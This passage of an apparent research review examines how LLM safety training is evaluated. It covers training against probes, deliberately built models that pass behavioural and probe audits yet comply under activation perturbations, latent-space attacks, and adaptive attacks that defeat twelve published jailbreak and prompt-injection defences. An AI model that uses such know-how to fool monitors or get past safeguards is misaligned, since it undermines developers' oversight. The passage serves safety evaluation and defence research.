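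Lu and colleagues propose penalising movement only in the final layer's activations, on a few harmful requests. The final activation directly determines the scores for the next token, so no later layer can undo the constraint. When they applied the penalty to one earlier layer instead, more than half of the answers were harmful. In the final layer, it cut the average share of harmful answers across four tasks from 70.7% to 5.7% when a tenth of the training data was harmful. They note that the method does not directly protect against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged.

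### Why a penalised measurement is weak evidence

A measurement is evidence of safety only if safe and unsafe models tend to score differently on it. Suppose 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones have low drift. Finding low drift then triples the odds that a model is safe. If a training penalty on drift produces low drift in 99% of both groups, finding low drift leaves the odds unchanged.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. After training with a drift penalty, low drift shows only that the penalty worked, though high drift would still show that it had failed. To show that the model is safe, a developer needs a measurement that training did not optimise, such as ASR on new requests. Even without a direct penalty on drift, the score matching tested by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the refusal direction almost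 fixed in a model that still complied with many harmful requests.

Selecting a checkpoint is a milder form of optimisation. If a developer saves fifty checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest drift, its low drift partly results from the selection.

### Training against a probe

A probe can provide a training signal that the model's text does not. For example, a probe for lying might penalise a false answer that a human reader would accept. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes still work after a model has been trained against them. They chose toxicity because a text classifier can check the result, and they trained Gemma-3-1B in two ways.

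In the first method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. A probe chose the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. In the second method, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of toxicity. The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUROC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, those held out from training, and new ones trained afterwards.

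| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
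| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. DPO with probes therefore reduced toxicity, while the penalty only slightly limited an increase. Retrained probes had an AUROC of at least 0.926 after every run that used probes. The lowest AUROC came from the model trained with a text classifier, so a probe can lose accuracy even if the model isn't trained against it.

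Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the information because the model must still distinguish the replies the probe marks as preferred from those it marks as rejected. The penalty, by contrast, directly rewards any change in the activations that lowers the probe's score. These explanations are tentative. The study used one small model and one random seed, and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

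A probe can also have a high AUROC and still fail in practice. Suppose toxic replies score 0.8, harmless ones score 0.6, and the alarm threshold is 0.7. If training lowers every score by 0.2, the probe still ranks toxic replies above harmless ones, so its AUROC stays at 1, but it never raises an alarm. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened under the penalty, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

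### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a clear case of such a shift. The researchers started with two models that readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe gave each answer token a score z, where a positive score meant harmful. The loss was

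loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the first term's total, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary instructions.

With a frozen probe, the first term fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary. In the other main condition, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using labelled answers run through the current model, and this made the models much safer.

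The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where 1 is most harmful. A prefill attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer.

| Model | Direct request | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama with refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
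| Llama, frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The low scores under prefill are impressive because the original Llama was highly vulnerable to that attack. The GCG scores are weaker evidence because, before training, both models gave less harmful answers under this version of the attack than when asked directly. The researchers ran GCG separately on each checkpoint but did not design the attacks to get around the probe training, and they acknowledge that the results do not establish security.

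They chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three capability tests, but the score on a single test could fall further. With the updated probe, Mistral's instruction-following score fell from 45% to 39%. The training loss also did not specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be. The chosen models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text. In one example, Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Measured over-refusal was at most 6%, but a test that counts refusals may miss nonsensical answers to harmless prompts.

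The safety was also easy to remove. After further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the score of the Llama model trained with 16 probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on direct requests. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct went only from 0.11 to 0.12. (A newer version of the judge scored this test, so the starting values differ slightly from the table.)

### When monitoring survives

New probes detected harmfulness about as well after this training as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 in the models trained with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. Its honesty score under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and new probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Training against a probe therefore does not necessarily destroy the information that a later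 monitor uses.

The two studies suggest some conditions for this. Evaluators must be able to refit their probes on the current model, which requires labelled examples. Continuous updating helped change behaviour in the 2026 study, and preference-based training seemed to help preserve probe accuracy in Wehner and Fritz's experiment. Other training methods may give worse results, since models can be trained to hide internal states from monitors.

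A successful new probe does not show that the model is safe. After training against the frozen probe, new probes had an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, but both models still gave harmful answers. The main test used labelled answers from an existing dataset, so it did not measure how well the new probes would detect harmful answers that the trained model wrote. Probe performance can also vary between datasets. On the benchmark that measured honesty under pressure, new probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 even before training, and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

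### Practical safeguards

Developers who train a model against a probe should keep a second probe out of both the loss and checkpoint selection. The second probe should be trained on different examples, and preferably on a different layer, so that the two are less likely to fail together. This protection is only partial, because a shift that affects all activations could make both probes inaccurate.

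Evaluators should also retrain a probe at each checkpoint, reset its alarm threshold, and report its accuracy alongside that of the original probe. The test examples should include answers written by the current model. If training uses updated probes, evaluators need separate ones, because the updated probes are also training targets.

Evidence for safety should come from an independent stress test that uses new attacks on requests not used in training or checkpoint selection. The 2026 study followed part of this advice by selecting checkpoints on one set of requests and attacking them on another. A fuller test would include attackers who know about the probe, and a person should read some of the answers to harmful and harmless prompts. If users can fine-tune the model, evaluators should also repeat the tests after harmless fine-tuning, which removed almost all of Llama's safety gains.

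## Models built to pass both behavioural and internal checks

Training can give a model good scores on an internal measurement without making it safe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built three extreme examples. These models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the safe models they came from, and a probe cannot tell them apart from the originals. When the researchers slightly changed the models' activations, they complied with 54% to 86% of harmful requests. The audit gap is the difference between what ordinary checks find and what an intervention like this can reveal.

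The three models show that an audit gap can exist, but not that it is common. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained the weakness into these models, and they found no weakness as large in four released chat models. Some passive checks that the team did not run might have caught the altered models.

### Observing a model and intervening on it

Jiang and colleagues sort safety tests by whether the tester examines the model's outputs or its internals, and by whether the tester only observes the model or also intervenes on it.

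| | Observing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send fixed requests and read the answers | Search for prompts that make this particular model comply |
| Internals | Apply a probe to the normal activations | Change the activations and see whether the model complies |

A static audit is a test that only observes. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts counts as one because nobody has adapted the prompts to the model under test. By this definition, Lan and colleagues ran a static audit when they replayed old attacks on later checkpoints.

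A fixed probe on normal activations is also a static audit, even though it uses the model's internals, because it measures only the states that the model enters without interference. Suppose two models each comply with a harmful request when their activation along one direction exceeds a threshold, which is 10 for the first model and 2.1 for the second. If the request produces an activation of 2 in both, both refuse and the probe gives the same result for each. Raising the activation by 0.5 makes only the second model comply.

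A more accurate probe would not solve this problem. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's answer would be unsafe. The AUROC was 0.983 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. On one request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which Llama refused, a probe for harmful requests scored 0.998 and the probe for unsafe answers scored 0.069. But a perfect probe for unsafe answers would correctly predict that a model with a hidden weakness will refuse as long as nobody interferes with it.

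Probes can also fail when someone tampers with a model's activations. Li and colleagues did this to mislead an older set of probes and reversed the probes' rankings in all ten cases they tested. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) likewise warns that evaluators who rely only on probes can overestimate how safe a model will be under perturbation.

### Dissociated models and the checks they passed

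Jiang and colleagues started from the safety-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests when its activations were untouched, and to comply when the researchers added a small fixed vector to the activations at one middle layer. The vector's length was 6% of the average activation length at that layer. Training also kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original's. They call the result a dissociated model because its normal behaviour no longer reflects how it behaves when its activations are slightly changed.

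The table shows the static audits. Each cell gives the original model first and the dissociated model second.

| Static audit | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with plain harmful requests (60) | 0%, 0% | 1.7%, 0% | 13.3%, 5.0% |
| Complied with fixed jailbreaks (15) | 6.7%, 0% | 0%, 33.3% | 20.0%, 26.7% |
| Answered harmless prompts (25) | 96%, 96% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |
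| Probe gap | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |

The probe gap is a probe's average score on unsafe answers minus its average score on refusals, so the maximum is 1. The researchers trained the probes on the original model's activations and applied them unchanged to the dissociated model. The two models' gaps differ by at most 0.002, so the probes did not reveal the weakness.

However, this probe only had to distinguish refusals from compliant answers to the same requests, using activations averaged over each supplied answer. Those texts are so different that almost any working language model would represent the difference. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of safety, even for the original models.

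The behavioural audit was also small, with only 15 fixed jailbreaks. The dissociated Llama complied with five of them and the original Llama with none. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to chance because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625) and the dissociated Gemma did slightly better than the original Gemma. But a later attack using prompts also succeeded more often on the dissociated Llama. A larger set of fixed jailbreaks might have exposed that model without any intervention.

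### What the interventions found

Interventions separated the dissociated models from their originals much more clearly. The cells again give the original model first.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied under an optimised push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Complied under a random push of the same length | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Complied under a push along a known harmful direction | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
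| Fine-tuning steps to 80% harmful compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The optimised push is the most important test. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers searched for a change to the activations that would make the model comply. They searched at the layer where they had trained the weakness and allowed changes up to the size of the training push, but they did not give the search the direction of that push. The resulting changes still made the dissociated models comply far more often than the originals.

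The higher figures for the known harmful direction are less informative, because the researchers had trained the models to comply under much the same push. These figures mainly confirm that the training worked. They also come from only 24 requests.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples gave the same ranking. The researchers tested the models every five steps, and the dissociated models had passed 80% compliance by the first test in every run. With harmful examples from a different source, they took 5 to 13.3 steps on average to reach that level, compared with 11.7 to 20 for the originals, so their lead did not come only from seeing familiar examples again.

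Two further measurements help explain how a model can refuse while being so close to compliance. The researchers made an openly harmful version of each model, then placed the dissociated model's state at the last prompt token on a scale from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the harmful version). On harmful prompts, the dissociated models averaged 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer. By the final layer, the averages had fallen to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. The later layers seem to turn an internal state that would lead to compliance into a refusal.

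The other measurement supports this explanation. The researchers copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the original models, whose later layers had not had the extra training. The original models then complied with 17% (Gemma), 55% (Llama) and 43% (Qwen) of harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own activations.

### Passive checks that might have worked

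These measurements also suggest that a different static audit might have caught the dissociated models. At the last prompt token, their middle-layer activations had moved almost all the way to those of the harmful version. The probe missed this because it used only the answer tokens.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a static auditor could not have measured this movement, because that requires an openly harmful version of the model. Their scale does require one, but an auditor who has the original model can measure total drift without it. If the activations have moved 99% of the distance along one line, their total movement must be at least that large. It is less clear what the auditor should conclude from large drift, because harmless fine-tuning and useful safety training can also cause it.

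Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a passive comparison of this kind. The method uses pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests to compute an activation direction at the last prompt token. It flags a model if the cosine with a clean model's direction is below 0.8, or if the separation between the two groups has changed by 20% or more. A Llama 3.1 8B model with its weights edited to remove refusals had a cosine of 0.30, so the check would flag it. A similarly modified Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.84, which would pass the cosine test.

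The method also missed DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with 97% of harmful requests. Its direction and separation were both largely intact. DarkIdol is almost the reverse of a dissociated model, because its internals looked safe while its answers were openly harmful, which a few plain requests would have shown.

The strongest evidence for passive measurement comes from *N-GLARE* (2025), which reports results for more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies. A measure based only on activations reproduced the safety rankings from the attacks, using less than 1% of the computing time. This is a good reason to screen ordinary models with passive measures. It is weaker evidence about models built to pass those measures, because a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

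### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Compliance rates show whether a model failed under a given push. To measure how much damage a push does for its size, Jiang and colleagues define the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS):

LVS = max(0, S − S′) / (log(1 + L) + 0.0001)

S is the harmlessness score of the model's normal answer, and S′ is the score of its answer under the push. Higher scores mean safer answers. L is the length of the push, and the 0.0001 prevents division by a number close to zero. If a push of length 3 lowers the harmlessness score from 0.9 to 0.3, the LVS is 0.6 / log 4, or 0.43. If the same drop required a push of length 8, the LVS would be 0.6 / log 9, or 0.27.

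An openly harmful model has an LVS near zero. If its normal answer and its answer under the push both score 0.1, the numerator is zero. A low LVS can therefore mean either that a model's safety is hard to damage or that the model was already unsafe, so evaluators need to report the model's normal compliance rate alongside it.

At the middle layer, the median LVS was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the dissociated models as in their originals. It rose from 0.22 to 0.56 for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen. For Qwen, however, the confidence interval for the request-by-request difference between the two models included zero.

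The score also has technical weaknesses. Because it uses the logarithm of the push's length, it does not measure damage per unit of length. If the same drop in harmlessness takes a push of length 200 instead of 100, the LVS falls by only 13%. The length also grows with the number of tokens in the prompt and the typical size of the model's activations, so comparing scores between model families is unreliable. In Llama, the LVS reached 25.4 at the input to the first layer, which Jiang and colleagues treat as an artefact.

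The automatic harmlessness scorer can also miss failures. At Qwen's last layer, the LVS was zero, although the HarmBench judge classified 25% of the answers as harmful. The compliance rates are therefore better evidence than the LVS, and Jiang and colleagues also rely on them for their main comparison.

### What a random push rules out

A large enough perturbation could make almost any model's safety training fail, so a successful activation attack needs a control. Jiang and colleagues applied random perturbations of the same size as the optimised ones, and no model complied with more than 12% of requests. The dissociated models' failures therefore depended on the direction of the perturbation, not just its size.

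This does not show that only one direction is dangerous. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined what random controls can establish, using a direction that affects whether Qwen3-14B agrees with a user's false statements. Random directions, which were nearly perpendicular to the chosen one, averaged 26.5% of its effect, but directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect. Many different directions can therefore have a much larger effect than random ones. The result comes from one behaviour at one layer.

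Jiang and colleagues gave the optimised and random pushes the same length, which is a reasonable way to hold both to the same limit. But pushes of equal length may also disturb a model by different amounts. The random pushes may have changed the model's output less overall, which could account for part of the difference in compliance. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

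The comparison with the original models matters at least as much as the random control. An optimised push should beat a random one in most models, because the search selects for compliance. There is evidence of an audit gap when the same search, with the same budget, succeeds much more often on the dissociated model than on its original. This evidence is strongest for Gemma and Llama, because the original Qwen already complied with 48% of requests.

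A single random direction can also be misleading. In their tests along a known harmful direction, Jiang and colleagues drew only one random direction per layer. Pushing along the random direction at four times the usual length raised compliance to 92% in the dissociated Qwen but left it at zero in Gemma and Llama. Qwen seems to stop refusing under any large disturbance, while the other two models have a more specific weakness.

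### Testing every layer with larger pushes

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, propose a broader test. They push the activations at each layer in turn and measure how the push affects the probability of the model's original safe answer:

NLL = −(sum of log p over the tokens of the original answer)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. If an answer has two tokens and a push lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.5, the NLL rises from 0.21 to 1.39. The evaluator doesn't have to specify a harmful answer to use this measure. But a higher NLL means only that the original wording has become less likely, and the model might still refuse in different words. Gu and colleagues therefore also had a judge check the new answers.

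The study tested 12 models on 100 harmful requests each. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful answers in four chat models when random pushes were applied.

| Model | No push | Weakest single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |

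These rates are far higher than the 12% maximum for random pushes in the main tests by Jiang and colleagues, most likely because Gu and colleagues use much larger pushes. They rescale each random push to match the mean and spread of the activation, which makes it as long as the activation, or about 17 times as long as the 6% push. Their results show that large pushes often break refusals, but not that a small push would be enough to make these models comply.

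The last column also exaggerates the weakness, because each request has dozens of chances to fail. If the judge wrongly counted 5% of answers as harmful at each of 28 layers, and these errors were independent, 76% of requests would have at least one false success. Real errors probably cluster on the same requests, which would make the effect smaller, but the judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of answers in a separate check. The figure for the weakest single layer is more trustworthy, though for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 42%, 56% and 65% with three random seeds.

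Testing every layer is still a valuable part of the proposal, because the weakest layer can move. After Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to resist these pushes, the failure rate at its weakest layer fell from 36% to 13%, and the weakest layer moved from layer 14 to layer 19. An evaluator who retested only layer 14 could overestimate the improvement. In the dissociated Gemma, the 6% push along the known direction worked only at the layer Jiang and colleagues had chosen. They knew to attack there, but an outside auditor could easily miss it.

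### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had safety training, including Llama-3-8B-RR, which had extra training to disrupt harmful internal states. The fifth, Dolphin, is a fine-tuned model that rarely refuses. The researchers had no openly harmful versions of these models for comparison, so they used a push that made harmful requests look more like harmless ones. The table shows compliance with 60 harmful requests.

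| Model | No push | Optimised push | Random push | Push towards harmless | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

None of the four safety-trained models had a weakness like that of the dissociated models. Qwen complied with 16 requests when pushed towards harmless and 8 when pushed in the random direction. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but much smaller than the differences in the dissociated models.

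The survey is too small to show how rare the problem is. Even a result of zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Four models are also too few to tell us much about deliberate sabotage, where the person who alters the model may choose a weakness that the usual tests miss. All the models, built and released, are small by current standards.

### Whether activation attacks are a real threat

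Anyone who can run a model's weights on their own computer can change its activations, so these attacks are a direct threat to openly released models. But there are usually simpler ways to remove refusals, such as fine-tuning the model or ablating its refusal direction. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot change its activations directly. In that case an activation attack measures a safety margin, and evaluators need separate evidence that a smaller margin makes prompt attacks easier.

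In one test, Jiang and colleagues used GCG to search for attack prompts against the original and dissociated versions of Llama, with 25 harmful requests and the same settings for both. The attack succeeded on 13 requests (52%) for the dissociated model and 4 (16%) for the original. The search's target was the opening words of a compliant answer. In the runs that reached this target, the search took a median of 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original.

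This is good evidence that the hidden weakness also made the dissociated Llama easier to attack through prompts. However, the test covered only one model and 25 requests, and the researchers do not claim that prompts alone can exploit dissociated models in general. GCG also uses the model's weights to guide its search, so the test does not show what an attacker who can only send prompts could find.

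Evidence from more models is mixed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 models after training meant to remove dangerous biology knowledge. When activation attacks recovered more of this knowledge from a model, prompt attacks tended to recover more too. Among nine fine-tuned models, nearly all trained to refuse, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack, which they attribute to the small number of models. The success of attacks on the internals of those nine models did correlate well with the success of one proprietary attack that uses several turns of conversation. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, so other families might behave differently.

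A model can also resist activation attacks and still be easy to attack with prompts. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B-it complied with at most 2% of requests under any push. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tested six models before and after merging in the weights of models with other skills, such as mathematics. Gemma-2-9B seemed the safest on plain requests, with an ASR of 2% after a mathematics merge, but its ASR was 60% when the researchers put the requests into jailbreak templates. The merge did not cause this weakness, since the unmerged model's ASR under the templates was 64%. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but a model that resists activation attacks clearly still needs to be tested with prompt attacks.

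## Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

When every attack on a model fails, the model may be robust or the attacks may be too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attack success rate (ASR) rose above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

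Circuit Breakers is the most relevant of the twelve to safety fine-tuning, because it trains a model's activations directly. Its developers reported low success rates for many attacks, including some with access to the model's internals. Other teams have since raised those rates to between 70% and 100%.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Nasr and colleagues criticise two common ways of testing a defence. Some developers use a fixed set of known attack prompts. Others run a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. A defence can pass the first test by blocking familiar prompts, or the second by disrupting one search method, and still fail against other attacks.

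Researchers had the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs such as slightly altered images that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warned that other researchers quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. Robustness is hard to evaluate because it concerns the worst case. For an image x with correct label y, one common definition is

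worst-case loss = average over images of (the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ within distance ε of x)

where f is the classifier and L measures its error. Evaluators can estimate the average from a few hundred images, but they can rarely compute the largest error for each one. An attack finds one bad x′, and there may be worse ones. Random testing is much weaker still. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

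Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to design attacks for each defence and to assume that the attacker knows how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen image defences. It aimed to judge whether each original evaluation was adequate, and it notes that some of the defence techniques may still improve robustness.

Simple automated attacks reliably break image defences with little computation. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and skilled people often do better, so Nasr and colleagues used both automated attacks and human attackers.

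### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The table gives the main results. The figures for the filters and MELON come from tests on one underlying model, and results on other models were sometimes lower.

| Approach | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Spotlighting | ASR above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Fine-tune the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
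| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter suspicious text | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| Use a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 95% |

Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, so most of the study provides evidence about how to test defences and little about refusal.

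The four kinds of attack used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers with full access to the model's weights and internal states, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who can see only its text. They assume that all three have plenty of compute. They chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence, and checked successes by hand. For the human attacks, they held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

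The ASR changed most strikingly for the two prompt-based defences against injection, rising from as low as 1% to above 95%. Results for individual models are less uniform. Each cell below gives the ASR under a fixed attack template, then under adaptive search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
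| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. The model's ASR was only 5% without Spotlighting, so Spotlighting contributed little to the low rate. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, even with no defence. A developer who tested only the defended version could easily have mistaken the model's own resistance to one template for the effect of the defence.

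GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the 95% figure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the other three models well, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting cut adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%. This may be real but partial protection, although the search varies a lot between runs and was run only once per scenario.

PIGuard also gave some protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reducing adaptive ASR from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the system completed fell from 74% to 39%.

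### The idea behind Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but that the model must pass through harmful internal states to write it. If training disrupts those states, the defence should work whatever prompt the attacker uses. This would avoid the weakness of methods such as R2D2, which train on particular attacks.

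Their main method, Representation Rerouting, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests and kept only the answers, because the requests would have triggered refusals. The other set contains ordinary conversations and examples of good refusals. Training minimises the sum

loss = c₁ × max(0, cosine of old and new activations on harmful text) + c₂ × distance between old and new activations on other text

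The first term pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction. If the original activation is (1, 0), a new activation of (0.8, 0.6) has a loss of 0.8, and (0, 1) has a loss of zero. Turning it further, to (−1, 0), leaves the loss at zero. The second term keeps other activations close to their original values. At the start all the weight is on the first term (c₂ is zero), and by the end the two weights are equal.

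On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) under GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%. Average ASR over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's conversation score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00, but the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Cygnet, a related model that combines circuit breakers with other methods, had an ASR of zero in every test except one.

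Zou and colleagues also compared the trained Llama model's activations with the original's. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer, the two diverged sharply, even before the model wrote anything itself. The training had produced the intended internal change, at least on that text. But this result does not rule out harmful answers produced through internal states that the training left intact. Their own tests suggest a limit, because protection against a category of harm depended largely on how similar it was to the training data.

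### Three later tests

The original evaluation included an embedding attack, which alters the numbers that represent the prompt's words instead of the words themselves. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 9.6% for the protected Llama and 15.7% for a protected Mistral model. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported 100% for both, using the same kind of access and the same judge.

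Part of this increase came from a better attack and part from more tries. With the improved attack alone, ASR was 51.7% for Llama and 57.2% for Mistral. It reached 100% when Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. They also read 20 answers that the judge had marked as harmful and found one mistake.

The result refutes the claim of high robustness to embedding attacks. It does not show that Circuit Breakers is worse than other methods, because Schwinn and Geisler's attack also reached 100% on three models without it. Embedding attacks need direct access to the model, so they matter mostly for models with openly released weights.

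Human testers also did much better than the original results suggested. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave each experienced tester up to 30 minutes to get a model to comply with a harmful request through conversation. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests against Cygnet. They succeeded less often against the Representation Rerouting model, even though Cygnet had looked more robust under automated attacks.

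Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the conditions covered by the defence's claims. By that rule, the human attacks do not refute the original claim, but they show that it covered too little of how people use a chat model.

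The attack by Nasr and colleagues is a more direct test of the claim. It revised text prompts over repeated single-turn attempts and succeeded on every HarmBench request they tested. It also used the model's output probabilities, which not every company gives its customers.

"The Attacker Moves Second" groups Circuit Breakers with defences trained on existing attacks and says that such training does not generalise. This explanation is less convincing than the result, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers to avoid depending on known attack prompts. A more likely explanation is that harmful answers can arise from activations that their training data did not cover, though testing this would require measuring the activations during successful attacks.

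### The gap in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the attack success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each prompt-injection defence on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, these rates were 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The fixed attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

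*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed templates with an adaptive search on much stronger models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.17% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The adaptive search reached 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

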